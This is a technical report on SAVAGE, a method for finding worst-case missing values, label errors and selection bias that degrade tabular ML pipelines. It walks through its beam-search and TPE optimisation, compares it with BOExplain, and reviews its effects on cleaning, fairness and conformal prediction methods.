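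Label-dependent gaps are less plausible when the label is determined after the features are recorded. A brain injury exists before anyone asks about medication, so it can affect whether the answer is recorded. A lender records an applicant's job years before it knows whether the applicant will repay, so a job field left blank at that time cannot depend directly on repayment. The gap could still be related to repayment if something such as an unstable life affects both, or if a clerk edits old files after some borrowers default. SAVAGE's notation doesn't record when each column was filled in, so the user has to check.

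The clean test set is a larger problem. SAVAGE normally corrupts only the training data, so the model learns from data with missing values but is used on data without them. Catoire and colleagues call such a change a missingness shift. If values went missing in the same way in training and in use, label-dependent missingness could even improve predictions, because whether a value is missing would help predict the label.

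In the 1,000-row loan table from the start of this report, the model's AUC depends heavily on whether the test rows have the same kind of gaps as the training rows. Suppose the pipeline treats "missing" as a third value of X instead of filling gaps, and the adversary hides X with p = 0.95 where X = 1 and Y = 1. On average, the training table then has 20 positives and 100 negatives with a visible X = 1, so the share of positives is 0.17. The share for X = 0 is still 0.20, and every row with a gap is positive. The model's AUC is 0.20 on clean test rows and 0.88 on test rows with the same kind of gaps, which is better than the 0.80 of a model trained and tested on clean data.

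Whether a label-dependent pattern is realistic therefore depends on the test data too. In the emergency department, patients who cannot speak will keep arriving, so a clean test set would exaggerate the harm from the gaps. If the gaps came from a faulty form that the hospital has since replaced, a clean test set is appropriate. Catoire and colleagues warn mainly of the opposite shift, in which developers train on measurements that won't be available later.

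Banning the label from patterns would weaken the test considerably. The published search requires every pattern to include the label and the attribute that it corrupts. To check this rule, Zhu and colleagues tried all 5,619 graphs for hiding values in a single column of a table about employees, using an automated pipeline called H2O. All 16 graphs that lowered the AUC by at least 0.24 followed the rule, but 76 of the 204 graphs that lowered it by 0.16 to 0.24 did not. These counts combine patterns that lack the label with patterns that lack the hidden attribute, so they don't show exactly how much harm would remain without the label, though they suggest that it could be substantial.

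### One error type at a time

The framework can describe far more corruptions than the published search explores. Before the search, the user picks missing values, label errors or selection bias as the error type. SAVAGE then corrupts only one target, which is a single column for missing values, the label for label errors, and S for selection bias. Each target has its own noise variable, and the error type determines everything about the corruption function except the pattern.

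Under these restrictions, the graph is a list of columns with arrows into one node, so choosing a graph means choosing the columns that the pattern uses. A table with 20 attributes still has more than a million such lists. But the search excludes errors that share a noise variable, and in the policing example it could look for the worst label errors or the worst selection bias, but not the worst mixture of the two. Zhu and colleagues mention outliers and duplicate rows as possible extensions but did not test them.

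The restriction matters because errors that are harmless separately can do great harm together. In the 1,000-row table, flipping 150 labels among the 400 positives with a steady job leaves 250 positives out of 500 in the X = 1 group. Deleting 188 of those positives instead leaves 212 out of 312. Either way, the share of positives stays above the X = 0 group's 0.20, and the AUC stays at 0.80. If both errors occur, in different rows, only 62 of 312 are positive (0.199), and the AUC falls to 0.20. A user who searched for one type of error at a time, allowing each to affect up to 19% of the rows, would conclude that this pipeline was safe.

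## How SAVAGE searches: patterns first, then parameters

The notation in the previous section can express a huge number of corruptions, and testing each one requires running the whole pipeline. SAVAGE therefore splits the search for the worst corruption into two levels. The upper level chooses which attributes the pattern uses, such as age and job. The lower level chooses the bounds on each attribute and the probability p of corrupting a selected row.

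### One minimization in two levels

Zhu and colleagues write the objective as one minimum inside another. Lightly simplified, with T for the set of attributes in the pattern and θ for the bounds and the probability, it reads

min over T { min over θ of Ψ( A( c(D_train) ), D_test ) }

T and θ together define the corruption c, which must satisfy the user's constraints. As before, A is the pipeline and Ψ is the model's score on the test set.

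Both levels minimize the same score, so they amount to one minimization over all pairs of T and θ, and the split only organizes the search. Similarly, the lowest number in a grid is the same whether one scans all the cells or finds the lowest number in each row and then compares the rows.

Attacks on individual rows are bi-level in a stronger sense. The attacker maximizes the loss on held-out rows, while the victim minimizes the loss on the training table. These problems can't be combined into one because the attacker doesn't choose the victim's parameters. If the attacker solves the inner problem, the victim's training, badly, the results are misleading because the poisoned row is tuned against a model that the victim will never train.

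SAVAGE treats A, which includes the victim's training, as a black box. Each pair of T and θ it tries is therefore a complete attack with its own score. If the lower level stops too early, SAVAGE returns a weaker attack than the worst one, but the attack's score still matches the damage it does, apart from random noise.

SAVAGE's upper level starts with one attribute and adds others gradually, so the patterns stay short and the lower level has few parameters to tune at once. If the lower-level search were perfect and all attributes were numerical, it could start with all of them. Patterns on age and job can express any pattern on job alone, because the age range can cover all ages, so adding a numerical attribute never raises the lowest achievable AUC. (This doesn't hold for a condition that picks a single category, since no single category covers everyone.) But with 20 numerical attributes,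 the search would have to tune 40 bounds and a probability at once, and nobody could check the resulting 20-condition pattern for plausibility.

### Beam search over the attributes

For the upper level, SAVAGE uses beam search, which extends only the few most promising candidates at each step. The user sets the beam width B, the number τ of trials in each lower-level search, and the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm then works as follows:

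1. Make a list of candidates, one for each single attribute.
2. For each candidate, run the lower-level search for τ trials to find the most harmful bounds and probability.
3. Run the pipeline with these settings and record the score.
4. Add the candidates to the beam, which also holds the survivors of earlier rounds, and keep only the B patterns with the lowest scores.
5. Stop if this round has not improved on the best score so far.
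6. Otherwise, extend each pattern in the beam by each attribute that it lacks, and go back to step 2 with these new candidates.

When the search stops or reaches the maximum number of rounds, it returns the pattern with the lowest score in the beam.

In this invented example, a pipeline predicts loan repayment with an AUC of 0.80 on clean data, and the search hides values in the income column. Every pattern includes income and the label, for a reason explained below, and the search can also add age, job, region and housing. The beam width is 2.

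| Round | Lowest AUC found for each candidate | Beam after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | age 0.70; job 0.72; region 0.78; housing 0.79 | age; job |
| 2 | age + job 0.64; age + region 0.69; age + housing 0.71; job + region 0.71; job + housing 0.73 | age + job; age + region |
| 3 | age + job + region 0.65; age + job + housing 0.66; age + region + housing 0.68 | age + job; age + job + region |

Round 3 does not improve on 0.64, so the search stops and returns age + job. The two patterns that contain both age and job could have matched 0.64 by letting the extra range cover everyone. They scored slightly worse because the lower level had to tune more parameters in the same number of trials.

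The search tried 12 of the 15 possible combinations. This saves little with four attributes, but with 20 there are more than a million combinations, and a beam search of width 2 tries at most 38 new ones in each round after the first.

The beam search can also choose which column to damage, and Zhu and colleagues let it do so in most of their experiments with missing values.

### Tuning the bounds and the probability

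For the lower level, SAVAGE uses the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced for choosing the settings of neural networks. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of past trials to decide what to try next. A Parzen estimator turns a set of points into a smooth density by placing a small bell curve on each point and averaging the curves. "Tree-structured" means that some settings may exist only if another has a certain value. For example, a network has a third layer to configure only if it has at least three layers.

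The search runs in a loop:

1. Try a few random settings and record the score of each.
2. Split all the trials so far into a good group, which holds a fixed share γ of them with the best scores, and a bad group with the rest. For SAVAGE, the best score is the lowest AUC.
3. Fit one density to the good group and another to the bad group.
4. Pick the next setting where the good density is highest relative to the bad one.
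5. If this setting breaks a constraint, move it to one that does not.
6. Run the pipeline, record the score and return to step 2.

The ratio in step 4 follows from Bayes' theorem. The probability that a setting θ belongs among the best is

γ·good(θ) / ( γ·good(θ) + (1 − γ)·bad(θ) )

which rises whenever good(θ)/bad(θ) rises. Bergstra and colleagues derived the rule from the expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial would beat the threshold between the two groups. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, points out that in TPE this criterion is equivalent to the probability of beating the threshold at all, which is why the method tends to search close to its best trials.

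A single step on one parameter shows the procedure. Suppose the pattern is "age at most u", together with conditions on income and the label that stay fixed, and the search has tried ten values of u:

| u | 22 | 27 | 31 | 35 | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With γ = 0.2, the good group contains the two trials with the lowest scores, at u = 31 and u = 35, and the other eight trials form the bad group. The search centers a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years on each trial. It then draws candidates from the good group's density, say 29, 33, 37 and 43, and compares them.

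| Candidate u | Good density | Bad density | Ratio | Chance of being among the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 4.1 | 50% |
| 33 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 7.5 | 65% |
| 37 | 0.056 | 0.012 | 4.7 | 54% |
| 43 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.7 | 15% |

The next trial is u = 33. If its AUC is 0.65, it joins the good group and the densities shift a little.

Real implementations add refinements. Bergstra and colleagues set the width of each bell curve from the distance to the neighbouring trials and mixed in one broad curve covering the whole range. Watanabe found that without this broad curve, the search on a test function with several low points stayed at the first one it found. Bergstra and colleagues used γ = 0.15 and drew 100 candidates per step. For a categorical setting, TPE counts how often each value appears in a group and adds one to each count. If four values appear 2, 0, 1 and 0 times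 among the good trials, their probabilities are 3/7, 1/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the search can still pick a value it has not yet tried.

Bergstra and colleagues write l for the density of the good trials and g for the density of the rest, so their search looks for a high l/g. Zhu and colleagues swap these letters and look for a high g/l, so the two rules are the same. But someone who combined the ratio from one paper with the definitions from the other would choose u = 43, the worst of the four candidates.

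Step 5 keeps the search within the error budget. Suppose the pattern selects 200 of 1,000 rows, the budget is 10%, and TPE proposes p = 0.9. That would corrupt 180 rows on average, so SAVAGE has to adjust the proposal to fit the budget. It could lower p to 0.5 or narrow the age range until the pattern selects only 111 rows. Both changes corrupt about 100 rows but can do very different amounts of harm, and Zhu and colleagues do not specify which one SAVAGE uses.

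TPE suits this job because it needs only scores, handles both numbers and categories, and picks the next trial quickly. In the experiments of Bergstra and colleagues, after 200 trials TPE took about 10 seconds to propose a new setting, while a Gaussian process, the standard alternative, took about 150. TPE's tree structure means it could also search the upper level, by treating "use age: yes or no" as one more setting on which the age bounds depend, but Zhu and colleagues used a separate beam search for that level.

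### Rules, warm starts and cheap stand-ins

SAVAGE also uses rules of thumb to skip patterns that are unlikely to do much harm. The most important requires every pattern to include both the corrupted column and the label. If gaps in the income column depend only on income, the refilled column has the wrong distribution (covariate shift). If they also depend on the label, the relation between income and repayment changes too (concept drift), and the model learns the changed relation.

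The 1,000-row loan table shows why a beam search benefits from the rule. With an error budget of 35%, a condition on X or Y alone does almost no harm, but conditions on both reverse the model. A beam search that started from single attributes would give X and Y nearly the worst scores in the first round, and might drop both in favour of any attribute that reached 0.75. With the rule, every candidate contains both from the start. The rule also saves time, since it removed about two thirds of the patterns Zhu and colleagues tried on the employee table.

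Another rule limits the number of attributes in a pattern, because each added condition shrinks the group of rows the pattern selects. If five independent conditions each hold for 30% of rows, the pattern selects only 0.24% of the table, or 24 rows out of 10,000. Corrupting so few rows would rarely do the model much harm.

A warm start begins a search with the results of an earlier one that took less compute. SAVAGE can search on a small sample of the table or with a simple model, then use the patterns it found as the first candidates for the full table or the slower pipeline. It can also reuse the densities that TPE fitted, so the new search does not begin with random trials.

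When a pipeline was slow, Zhu and colleagues replaced it with a faster proxy throughout the upper level. They did this for four systems that choose cleaning steps automatically: H2O, AutoSklearn, BoostClean and DiffPrep. The proxy was iterative imputation, which repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others. SAVAGE took the worst set of attributes it found for the proxy and ran only the lower level, which searches for the bounds and probability, on the real system. For BoostClean and H2O, they also searched the real system directly, and the resulting AUC differed by less than 0.01.

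A proxy works well if the same patterns harm both it and the real pipeline, but this is not guaranteed. In the loan table, reversing the model takes more than 300 hidden cells if the pipeline fills gaps with the median, and more than 375 if it uses the mean. With a budget of 350 cells, a search that uses mean imputation as its proxy would find no harm in the pattern "X = 1 and Y = 1" and could discard it, even though the pattern would lower the AUC of the real, median-based pipeline to 0.20.

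### BOExplain, an earlier search over conditions

BOExplain, the system described in *Explaining Inference Queries with Bayesian Optimization* (Lockhart, Peng and colleagues, 2021), had already used TPE to tune conditions that select rows, but its goal was to help analysts find which rows of the data caused a surprising number in a model's output.

In the BOExplain example, a company trains a model to predict which customers will buy again, and the predicted share of repeat buyers looks too high. One website had network trouble for a few days, and its customers confirmed their purchases several times. The script that prepares the training data counted anyone with multiple purchases as a repeat buyer, so the model learned to predict that everyone on this website would buy again. The analyst gives BOExplain the pipeline, the table and two columns to examine, date and website. BOExplain tries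 a condition such as "date between 1 and 10 December and website = w", removes the rows that meet it, reruns the pipeline, and gives the new share of repeat buyers to TPE, which proposes the next condition. BOExplain returns the condition that lowers the share the most as its explanation.

This is almost exactly SAVAGE's lower level. Both systems use conditions made of ranges and equalities joined by "and", and both treat the pipeline as a black box. BOExplain in effect runs a selection-bias attack in which p is always 1 and the analyst picks the attributes. But BOExplain starts with a table that contains errors and looks for rows whose removal would fix the result, while SAVAGE starts with a table it treats as clean and looks for harmful corruptions. Zhu and colleagues cite BOExplain only as one of several works that use readable patterns, so they may have arrived at the same technique independently.

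BOExplain also handles two practical problems that any such search faces. It keeps the lower bound of a range below the upper one by tuning the lower bound and the length of the range. The second problem is that TPE has no information about a categorical value until it tries it, and a column may have many values. BOExplain therefore first removes the rows with each value in turn, ranks the values by the result, and treats the rank as a number. TPE can then use the result for one value to predict the effects of values with neighbouring ranks. BOExplain's first trials use combinations of the values that did best on their own, instead of random combinations.

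In one test, Lockhart and colleagues multiplied the prices of certain newer houses in one neighbourhood by ten, which affected 6% of the table, and asked why the average predicted price was so high. Each method had 200 seconds. BOExplain completed about 274 trials and random search about 1,148, but BOExplain came much closer to the right condition. It also beat Hyperband, which tests many random conditions on small samples of the data and drops the worst early. On average, BOExplain's result was 91 away from the target price, compared with 7,666 for Hyperband. The test was easier than real use because its objective used the average price that the model would predict without the corrupted rows, which a real analyst would not know.

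### Attributes that do harm only together

Beam search scores an attribute alone or together with the attributes already in the pattern. In the invented example above, suppose that hiding the incomes of tenants in the north would lower the AUC to 0.45, because only this group is small enough for the error budget to cover almost all of its incomes. Region and housing have the two worst scores in round 1, so the search drops both and never tests them together.

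Round 3 could still have found this attack, because the candidate age + region + housing includes it as the case in which the age range covers everyone, but the lower level found only 0.68. A beam of width 3 would have kept region after round 1 and tried region + housing in round 2. SAVAGE could also start from all pairs of attributes instead of single ones, which for 20 attributes means 190 candidates instead of 20. BOExplain has a similar weakness when it chooses its first trials, because it adds up the separate effects of the values.

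It is hard to say how often this happens in real tables. Zhu and colleagues compared beam search with 100 random patterns, and beam search did far more damage, but the comparison does not show how close it came to the worst pattern. They had run the lower-level search on all 5,619 patterns for the employee table, so they could have checked directly whether beam search finds one of the 16 worst, but they report only how the rules performed.

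### Too few trials

Every candidate gets the same number of trials, however many parameters it has. Suppose a pattern does serious harm only if each bound falls within a certain fifth of its range. A random trial meets this condition with probability 1/5 for one bound, 1/25 for two and 1/125 for three. If the search starts with ten random trials, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89% for one bound, 34% for two and 8% for three. For longer patterns, TPE therefore usually starts without a harmful example to learn from, and the search may rank a dangerous pattern below a harmless one.

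The problem is worse if the score has flat regions. In the loan table, the AUC is the same for any number of hidden cells below 300, so until a trial reaches 300, all the scores are equal and the split into good and bad trials is arbitrary.

The 2011 version of TPE, which Zhu and colleagues cite, also fits a separate density to each parameter, so it misses interactions between them. Suppose the two best trials so far are "age at most 30, p = 0.9" and "age at most 60, p = 0.3". Both age bounds and both probabilities then look good separately, so TPE rates "age at most 60, p = 0.9" and "age at most 30, p = 0.3" just as highly. The first may exceed the budget, and the second may corrupt too few rows to matter.

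Watanabe compared this version, which fits a separate density to each parameter, with one that fits a joint density to all of them. On a simple bowl-shaped function with two parameters, the separate densities spread trials along both axes, while the joint density concentrated them near the lowest point. Across 51 test problems with 200 trials each, the joint version was usually better, although separate densities did better on one function with many low points. Most of these problems did not involve corrupted tables, but a joint density seems the safer choice for SAVAGE because bounds and probabilities depend on each other through the error budget.

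All of these faults make SAVAGE miss damage rather than report damage that isn't there. If SAVAGE finds a pattern that ruins a model, the pipeline has a real weakness, but if it finds nothing, the search may have missed one.

### Lucky draws

The two-level version drops the expectation from the original objective, so each trial scores a single random draw instead of an average. Zhu and colleagues call this a heuristic choice and justify it by comparing it to ordinary model tuning, where people also train only one model per setting even though training is random.

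The comparison is weaker for corruptions, because a single draw can determine whether the model is good or useless. In the loan table, if the error budget is 29%, p can be at most 0.725 for the pattern "X = 1 and Y = 1". At that limit, the corruption hides 290 cells on average, ten short of the tipping point, and the expected AUC is about 0.72. But about 12% of draws hide more than 300 cells, and each of these gives an AUC of 0.20. If SAVAGE handles the budget by lowering p, every proposal above 0.725 becomes 0.725, so the search may well try that value many times. After 20 tries, the chance of at least one score of 0.20 is 92%, and the lower level keeps its lowest score.

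Step 3 of the beam search offers some protection against lucky draws. As published, the algorithm reruns the pipeline with the winning settings and ranks the pattern by the new score. The second run would usually give an AUC of 0.80, revealing that the first score was a lucky draw. But each pattern is still ranked by a single draw, and 0.80 and 0.20 are both far from the true average. It would be better to rerun the last few patterns on, say, 20 fresh draws each and compare the averages. Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds and reported the means, which makes their published figures more reliable than a single run.

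### Searching and reporting on the same test set

SAVAGE scores every trial on the test set and measures the final damage on that same set. Both published algorithms take the test table as input, and Zhu and colleagues describe no separate set of rows for checking the result. The search can therefore find patterns that happen to hurt the model on these test rows but would hurt it less on new ones. Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, measured the damage from their subgroup attacks on rows that the attacker had not seen.

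The size of the effect depends mostly on the size of the test set. If a model's true AUC is 0.75, its measured AUC on 200 test rows, half of them positive, has a standard error of about 0.034. The lowest of 500 independent measurements would fall about three standard errors, or 0.10, below the true value by chance. With 10,000 test rows, it would fall only about 0.015 below. Similar models scored on the same rows have correlated scores, so the real effect is smaller in both cases. It cannot explain a fall from 0.80 to 0.40, but it could account for much of a fall of 0.05 on a small table.

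BOExplain has the same problem. In a case study on product reviews, it found that long reviews labelled by workers in Turkey were lowering a model's accuracy, and that removing them raised accuracy from 93.75% to 95%. This is a gain of 17 correct answers on about 1,386 test reviews, and BOExplain had picked the condition by trying many of them on those same reviews. Lockhart and colleagues also checked the labels and found that 90% were correct in the suspicious group, compared with 93% overall, which modestly supports the explanation.

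The remedy needs hardly any extra computation. The tester splits the clean test rows into two parts, lets SAVAGE use only one during the search, and then scores the winning corruption once on the other. If the damage is much smaller on the second part, the search has partly fitted its pattern to the rows it used.

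## What the corruptions found by SAVAGE did to cleaning, fairness and uncertainty methods

Zhu and colleagues ran SAVAGE against three kinds of method used to cope with faults in real data: tools that clean a table, training methods that aim to treat groups equally, and methods that attach a margin of error to each prediction. They corrupted only the training table and averaged the results over five random seeds. The models were a logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units.

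| Table | Rows | Columns | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,000 | 3 | Income above $50,000 |
| Employee | 4,700 | 9 | Resignation |
| Credit Card | 30,000 | 8 | Default |
| SQF | 48,000 | 14 | Whether police frisked a person they stopped |
| HMDA | 3.2 million | 8 | Loan approval |
| Diabetes | 442 | 10 | Severity of the disease, a number |

A seventh table, of Indian patients, served only for a comparison with hand-written patterns, and there the test rows had gaps too.

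The preprint and the published version of the SAVAGE paper both say Adult has three columns, but the public table has 14 attributes, as Berti-Equille (2026) lists it in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*. The figure may be right, because logistic regression reached an F1 score of only 0.555 on the clean data, and it usually gets about 0.65 with all 14 attributes. But Zhu and colleagues drew 100 random patterns for Adult in another experiment, and three attributes plus the label allow only 45 combinations of damaged column and pattern. The number of columns matters because most of the results below come from Adult. If the table did have only three, an error in one of them damages a third of the model's inputs, and an imputation method has only two other columns from which to guess a hidden value.

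### Cleaning methods and missing values

The tests covered mean, median and iterative imputation and five other ways of handling gaps:

- KNN imputation averages the values from the most similar rows.
- H2O fills gaps with the mean and puts all columns on a common scale.
- AutoSklearn tries out combinations of preparation steps and models.
- BoostClean combines several ways of detecting and repairing errors.
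- DiffPrep tunes the preparation steps by gradient together with the model.

With logistic regression, hiding fewer than 10% of the values in one column lowered most methods' AUC by more than 0.05, and hiding 30% usually lowered it by more than 0.15. Zhu and colleagues measured these drops from the highest AUC that any method reached on clean data, so the drops are slightly overstated for methods whose own clean-data AUC was a little lower.

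SQF was the main exception. Every method lost less than 0.15 on it at 30%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the table having few highly predictive columns to attack. On Credit Card, DiffPrep and KNN imputation also stayed within 0.15 at 30%, and DiffPrep lost the least of all the methods.

KNN imputation did exceptionally well on Adult, and the 1,000-row loan table can show why this is possible. Suppose a second column Z, such as whether the applicant named an employer, agrees with X in 90% of rows, and the adversary hides X in all 400 rows where X = 1 and Y = 1. Among the rows that still show X, those with Z = 1 include 90 with X = 1 and 50 with X = 0, so imputing from similar rows fills in a 1 wherever Z = 1 and restores 360 of the 400 hidden values. The share of positives is then 0.78 where X = 1 and 0.26 where X = 0, and the AUC stays at 0.80. Median imputation would have turned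 all 400 into zeros and reversed the model. If no other column carries information about X, imputing from similar rows is no better than using the column's average.

Median imputation did worse than mean imputation in every experiment with missing values, because an adversary can flip the median of a binary column by hiding cells, as in the loan table. This takes fewer cells when the column is closer to balanced. With 550 ones and 450 zeros, hiding 101 ones makes the median 0, so median imputation fills all 101 cells with the wrong value, while the mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.50. With 900 ones and 100 zeros, the adversary would have to hide more than 800 cells.

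At a budget of 50%, the worst patterns that SAVAGE found for Adult and logistic regression gave these scores:

| Cleaning method | AUC on clean test rows | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| KNN imputation | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Iterative imputation | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| BoostClean | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| AutoSklearn | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Mean imputation | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| DiffPrep | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Median imputation | 0.36 | 0.00 |
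| H2O | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Six of the eight are below 0.5, so these models tend to rank high earners below low earners and do worse than a random ranking. Reversing the worst model's ranking would raise its score from 0.32 to 0.68, but the owner can't know to do this without clean labelled rows, because a check on held-out rows with the same gaps may look acceptable.

The two large standard deviations are a reason to treat the averages with some suspicion. A mean of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.14 may come from a mixture of models with badly reversed predictions and nearly useless ones, so the 0.03 difference between mean and median imputation matters little here.

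Zhu and colleagues conclude that adaptive tools such as DiffPrep work better than simple ones but are less stable. Their results support the second claim more clearly than the first. DiffPrep was the best method on Credit Card but among the worst on Adult at 50%, where plain KNN imputation was the best by a wide margin.

### Selection bias and label errors

With the same budget, SAVAGE did more damage by deleting rows or flipping labels than by introducing missing values. At 15%, either kind of error took every cleaning tool below an AUC of 0.6 on Adult, a worse result than with 30% missing values. At 25% on Employee, every tool fell below 0.45, about as low as with 50% missing values. This comparison left out the plain imputation methods because these errors leave no empty cells to fill in.

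According to Zhu and colleagues, the difference arises because deleted rows and flipped labels shift the relation the model has to learn, the probability of the label given the attributes, more than missing cells do. A hidden cell spoils only one column in its row, whereas a flipped label makes every column in the row count as evidence for the wrong answer. The loan table has only one attribute, so, as expected, flipping labels there has no advantage over hiding cells before median imputation, and both need more than 300 rows.

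The visibility of an error probably matters too, because wrong labels and absent rows leave no empty cells for a cleaning tool to detect. BoostClean, which targets all three error types, also scored no higher than 0.6 on Adult.

With a budget of only 5%, DiffPrep had the highest AUC in three of the four combinations of table and error type. AutoSklearn did well under selection bias and poorly otherwise. H2O was never the best but remained fairly stable. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity, because a tool with few choices is less able to adapt to the errors.

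### Which models suffered least

Random forests performed best. On Adult with 30% missing values, the best and worst cleaning methods differed by 0.1 AUC for random forests, 0.2 for decision trees and 0.3 for the neural network. On Employee, forests also had a clearly higher AUC than single trees and the neural network at all levels of corruption. Each tree in a forest is trained on a different sample of the rows and columns, so a column that causes errors in some trees may not cause errors in most of them.

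The spread of 0.1 to 0.3 measures how much the choice of cleaning method matters, which isn't quite the same as robustness, since eight models that did equally badly would have no spread. The main argument for forests is their higher scores. These comparisons also leave out DiffPrep, because its code supports only logistic regression.

Random forests are not robust to every error. Alparslan's single-row attacks reversed 98.7% of the predictions attacked in random forests but only 1.8% in logistic regression. This is compatible with the forest's robustness to other errors, because one wrong label hardly moves the coefficients of a logistic regression, while errors spread over a whole subgroup can move them a long way. A model chosen for its resistance to one kind of error might therefore be the worst choice for the other.

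### Fairness methods

A model satisfies equality of opportunity when it identifies the people who should get a positive prediction equally often in each group. If it identifies 60% of the men who earn more than $50,000 and 38% of the women who do, the gap is 0.22, where zero is ideal.

Zhu and colleagues tested four methods that aim to reduce such gaps, using the Adult dataset and logistic regression. Reweighing gives training rows weights that remove the statistical link between group and label. LFR (Learning Fair Representations) translates each row into new features meant to hide the group. Unlike these two, Fair Sampler was designed for faulty data. It selects training rows that look correctly labelled while balancing the groups. Fair Shift is designed for cases where the link between group and label differs between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

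With a budget of 10%, SAVAGE searched for the corruption that made the gap worst, so the losses in F1 are a by-product. On clean data, the ordinary model had an F1 of 0.555, and each of the four methods had an F1 of at least 0.471.

| Method | F1, label errors | Gap, label errors | F1, selection bias | Gap, selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Reweighing | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
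| LFR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair Sampler | 0.20 | 0.06 | not tested | not tested |
| Fair Shift | not tested | not tested | 0.35 | 0.13 |

LFR has the smallest gap, but its model is worthless. A model that identifies almost nobody as having a high income will have a small gap between men and women. Suppose the test set contains 800 men and 200 women with high incomes, and the model identifies five of the men and nobody else. Its F1 is 0.01. It has found 0.6% of the men and 0% of the women, so the gap also rounds to 0.01.

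The other F1 scores are also low. About a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a rule that labels everyone a high earner has an F1 of about 0.40 and a gap of exactly zero. That F1 is higher than any in the table, and the gap is smaller than any except LFR's, which is practically the same. Some of the lost F1 may be easy to recover by changing the cut-off above which the model predicts a high income, since corruption can shift the predicted probabilities without harming the ranking as much. Zhu and colleagues did not report AUC here, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from this shift.

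Reweighing widened the gap from 0.22 to 0.49 under label errors. It calculates its weights from the recorded labels, so it most likely gave extra weight to rows whose labels were false or unrepresentative. Fair Sampler narrowed the gap but reduced the remaining F1 by more than a third. Fair Shift came closest to success, narrowing the gap from 0.22 to 0.13 with almost the same F1 as the untreated model. It assumes that the overall shares of each label and each group stay the same between training and use, and selection bias breaks this assumption. For example, if an adversary deletes 10% of all rows and every deleted row is a high earner, the share of high earners drops from 25% to 17%. Zhu and colleagues call the violation in their experiment mild.

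The paper does not report gaps for clean data, so we cannot tell how much of the untreated model's 0.22 gap the corruption caused.

### Prediction intervals that miss too often

Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a range that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Set aside some of the training rows as a calibration set.
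2. Train the model on the rest.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions are off on the calibration rows.
4. Choose an error size that a large enough share of the calibration rows stay within.
5. Add and subtract that size around each new prediction.

With 99 calibration rows and a target of 80%, step 4 takes the 80th smallest error. If the new row comes from the same source as the calibration rows, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is an 80% chance that it is no larger than the 80th smallest calibration error. This holds even for a bad model, whose intervals are wide but still cover the truth at the target rate.

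*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) introduced CP-MDA-Nested, which adapts this procedure to missing values. It hides values in the calibration rows to match those missing from the new row. If a calibration row is also missing other values, the method hides those columns in the new row before comparing the two rows' errors.

Zhu and colleagues used SAVAGE to hide up to 30% of the values in one column of the Diabetes table and measured how often the intervals contained the true severity.

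| Target coverage | Method | Clean training data | Corrupted training data | Share of values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Split conformal | 96.2% | 91.7% | 22.7% |
| 95% | CP-MDA-Nested | 95.0% | 89.0% | 19.6% |
| 80% | Split conformal | 80.0% | 70.8% | 23.7% |
| 80% | CP-MDA-Nested | 81.6% | 73.5% | 20.3% |

The method designed for missing values did better than the standard one at the 80% target and worse at 95%. Zhu and colleagues blame its assumption that, once the attributes are known, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the label. SAVAGE's patterns are designed to violate that assumption.

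That is only part of the explanation, and perhaps the smaller part. Zaffran and colleagues proved that filling in the gaps and then applying split conformal prediction gives the promised average coverage whatever causes the gaps, even if they depend on the label. The proof requires the calibration rows and the new rows to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. SAVAGE broke this condition by putting gaps into the training table, from which the calibration rows come, and leaving the test rows clean. The assumption about the label is needed for a stronger guarantee, that coverage holds separately for each pattern of gaps, but the table above measures only average coverage.

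A small example shows how the two violations work together. Half of all patients have X = 0 and severity 0. The other half have X = 1 and severity 20 or 100 with equal probability. A corruption hides X whenever X = 1 and the severity is 100, and the pipeline treats "missing" as a third value. The model learns to predict 0 for X = 0, 20 for X = 1 and 100 for a missing X. It makes no errors on the calibration rows, so its intervals have zero width. On clean test rows, it predicts 20 for everyone with X = 1 and is wrong about half of them, so coverage is 75% whatever the target. Matching gaps, as CP-MDA-Nested does, cannot fix this, because it copies which cells are empty, and hiding X for a patient with severity 20 does not change the severity to 100.

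The owner could restore the guarantee with a clean calibration set, even if the training rows stayed corrupted. In the example, a quarter of the clean calibration errors would be 80, so intervals with a target coverage of 80% would extend 80 points in each direction. They would meet the target but be too wide to be of much use.

In their 2024 follow-up, Zaffran and colleagues tested a more general form of the method on 5 missing-at-random mechanisms and 11 missing-not-at-random ones, and coverage held for each pattern of gaps. When the gaps depended directly on the label, coverage failed unless the imputation was accurate, even though the test rows had the same kind of gaps.

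The size of the true coverage loss is uncertain. Diabetes has 442 rows, so if a fifth of them form the test set, a coverage near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points in each run. Since SAVAGE searches for corruptions and reports their effects on the same test rows, some of the 8 or 9 points lost at the 80% target are probably due to chance.

Later methods handle the problem with the label better, but not the difference between training and test data. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) guarantees coverage for each pattern of missing values, under any missingness mechanism, by reweighting the calibration rows after imputation. It still assumes that calibration and test rows come from the same distribution. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) guarantees coverage for every pattern that occurs in the calibration set, so it also relies on those rows.

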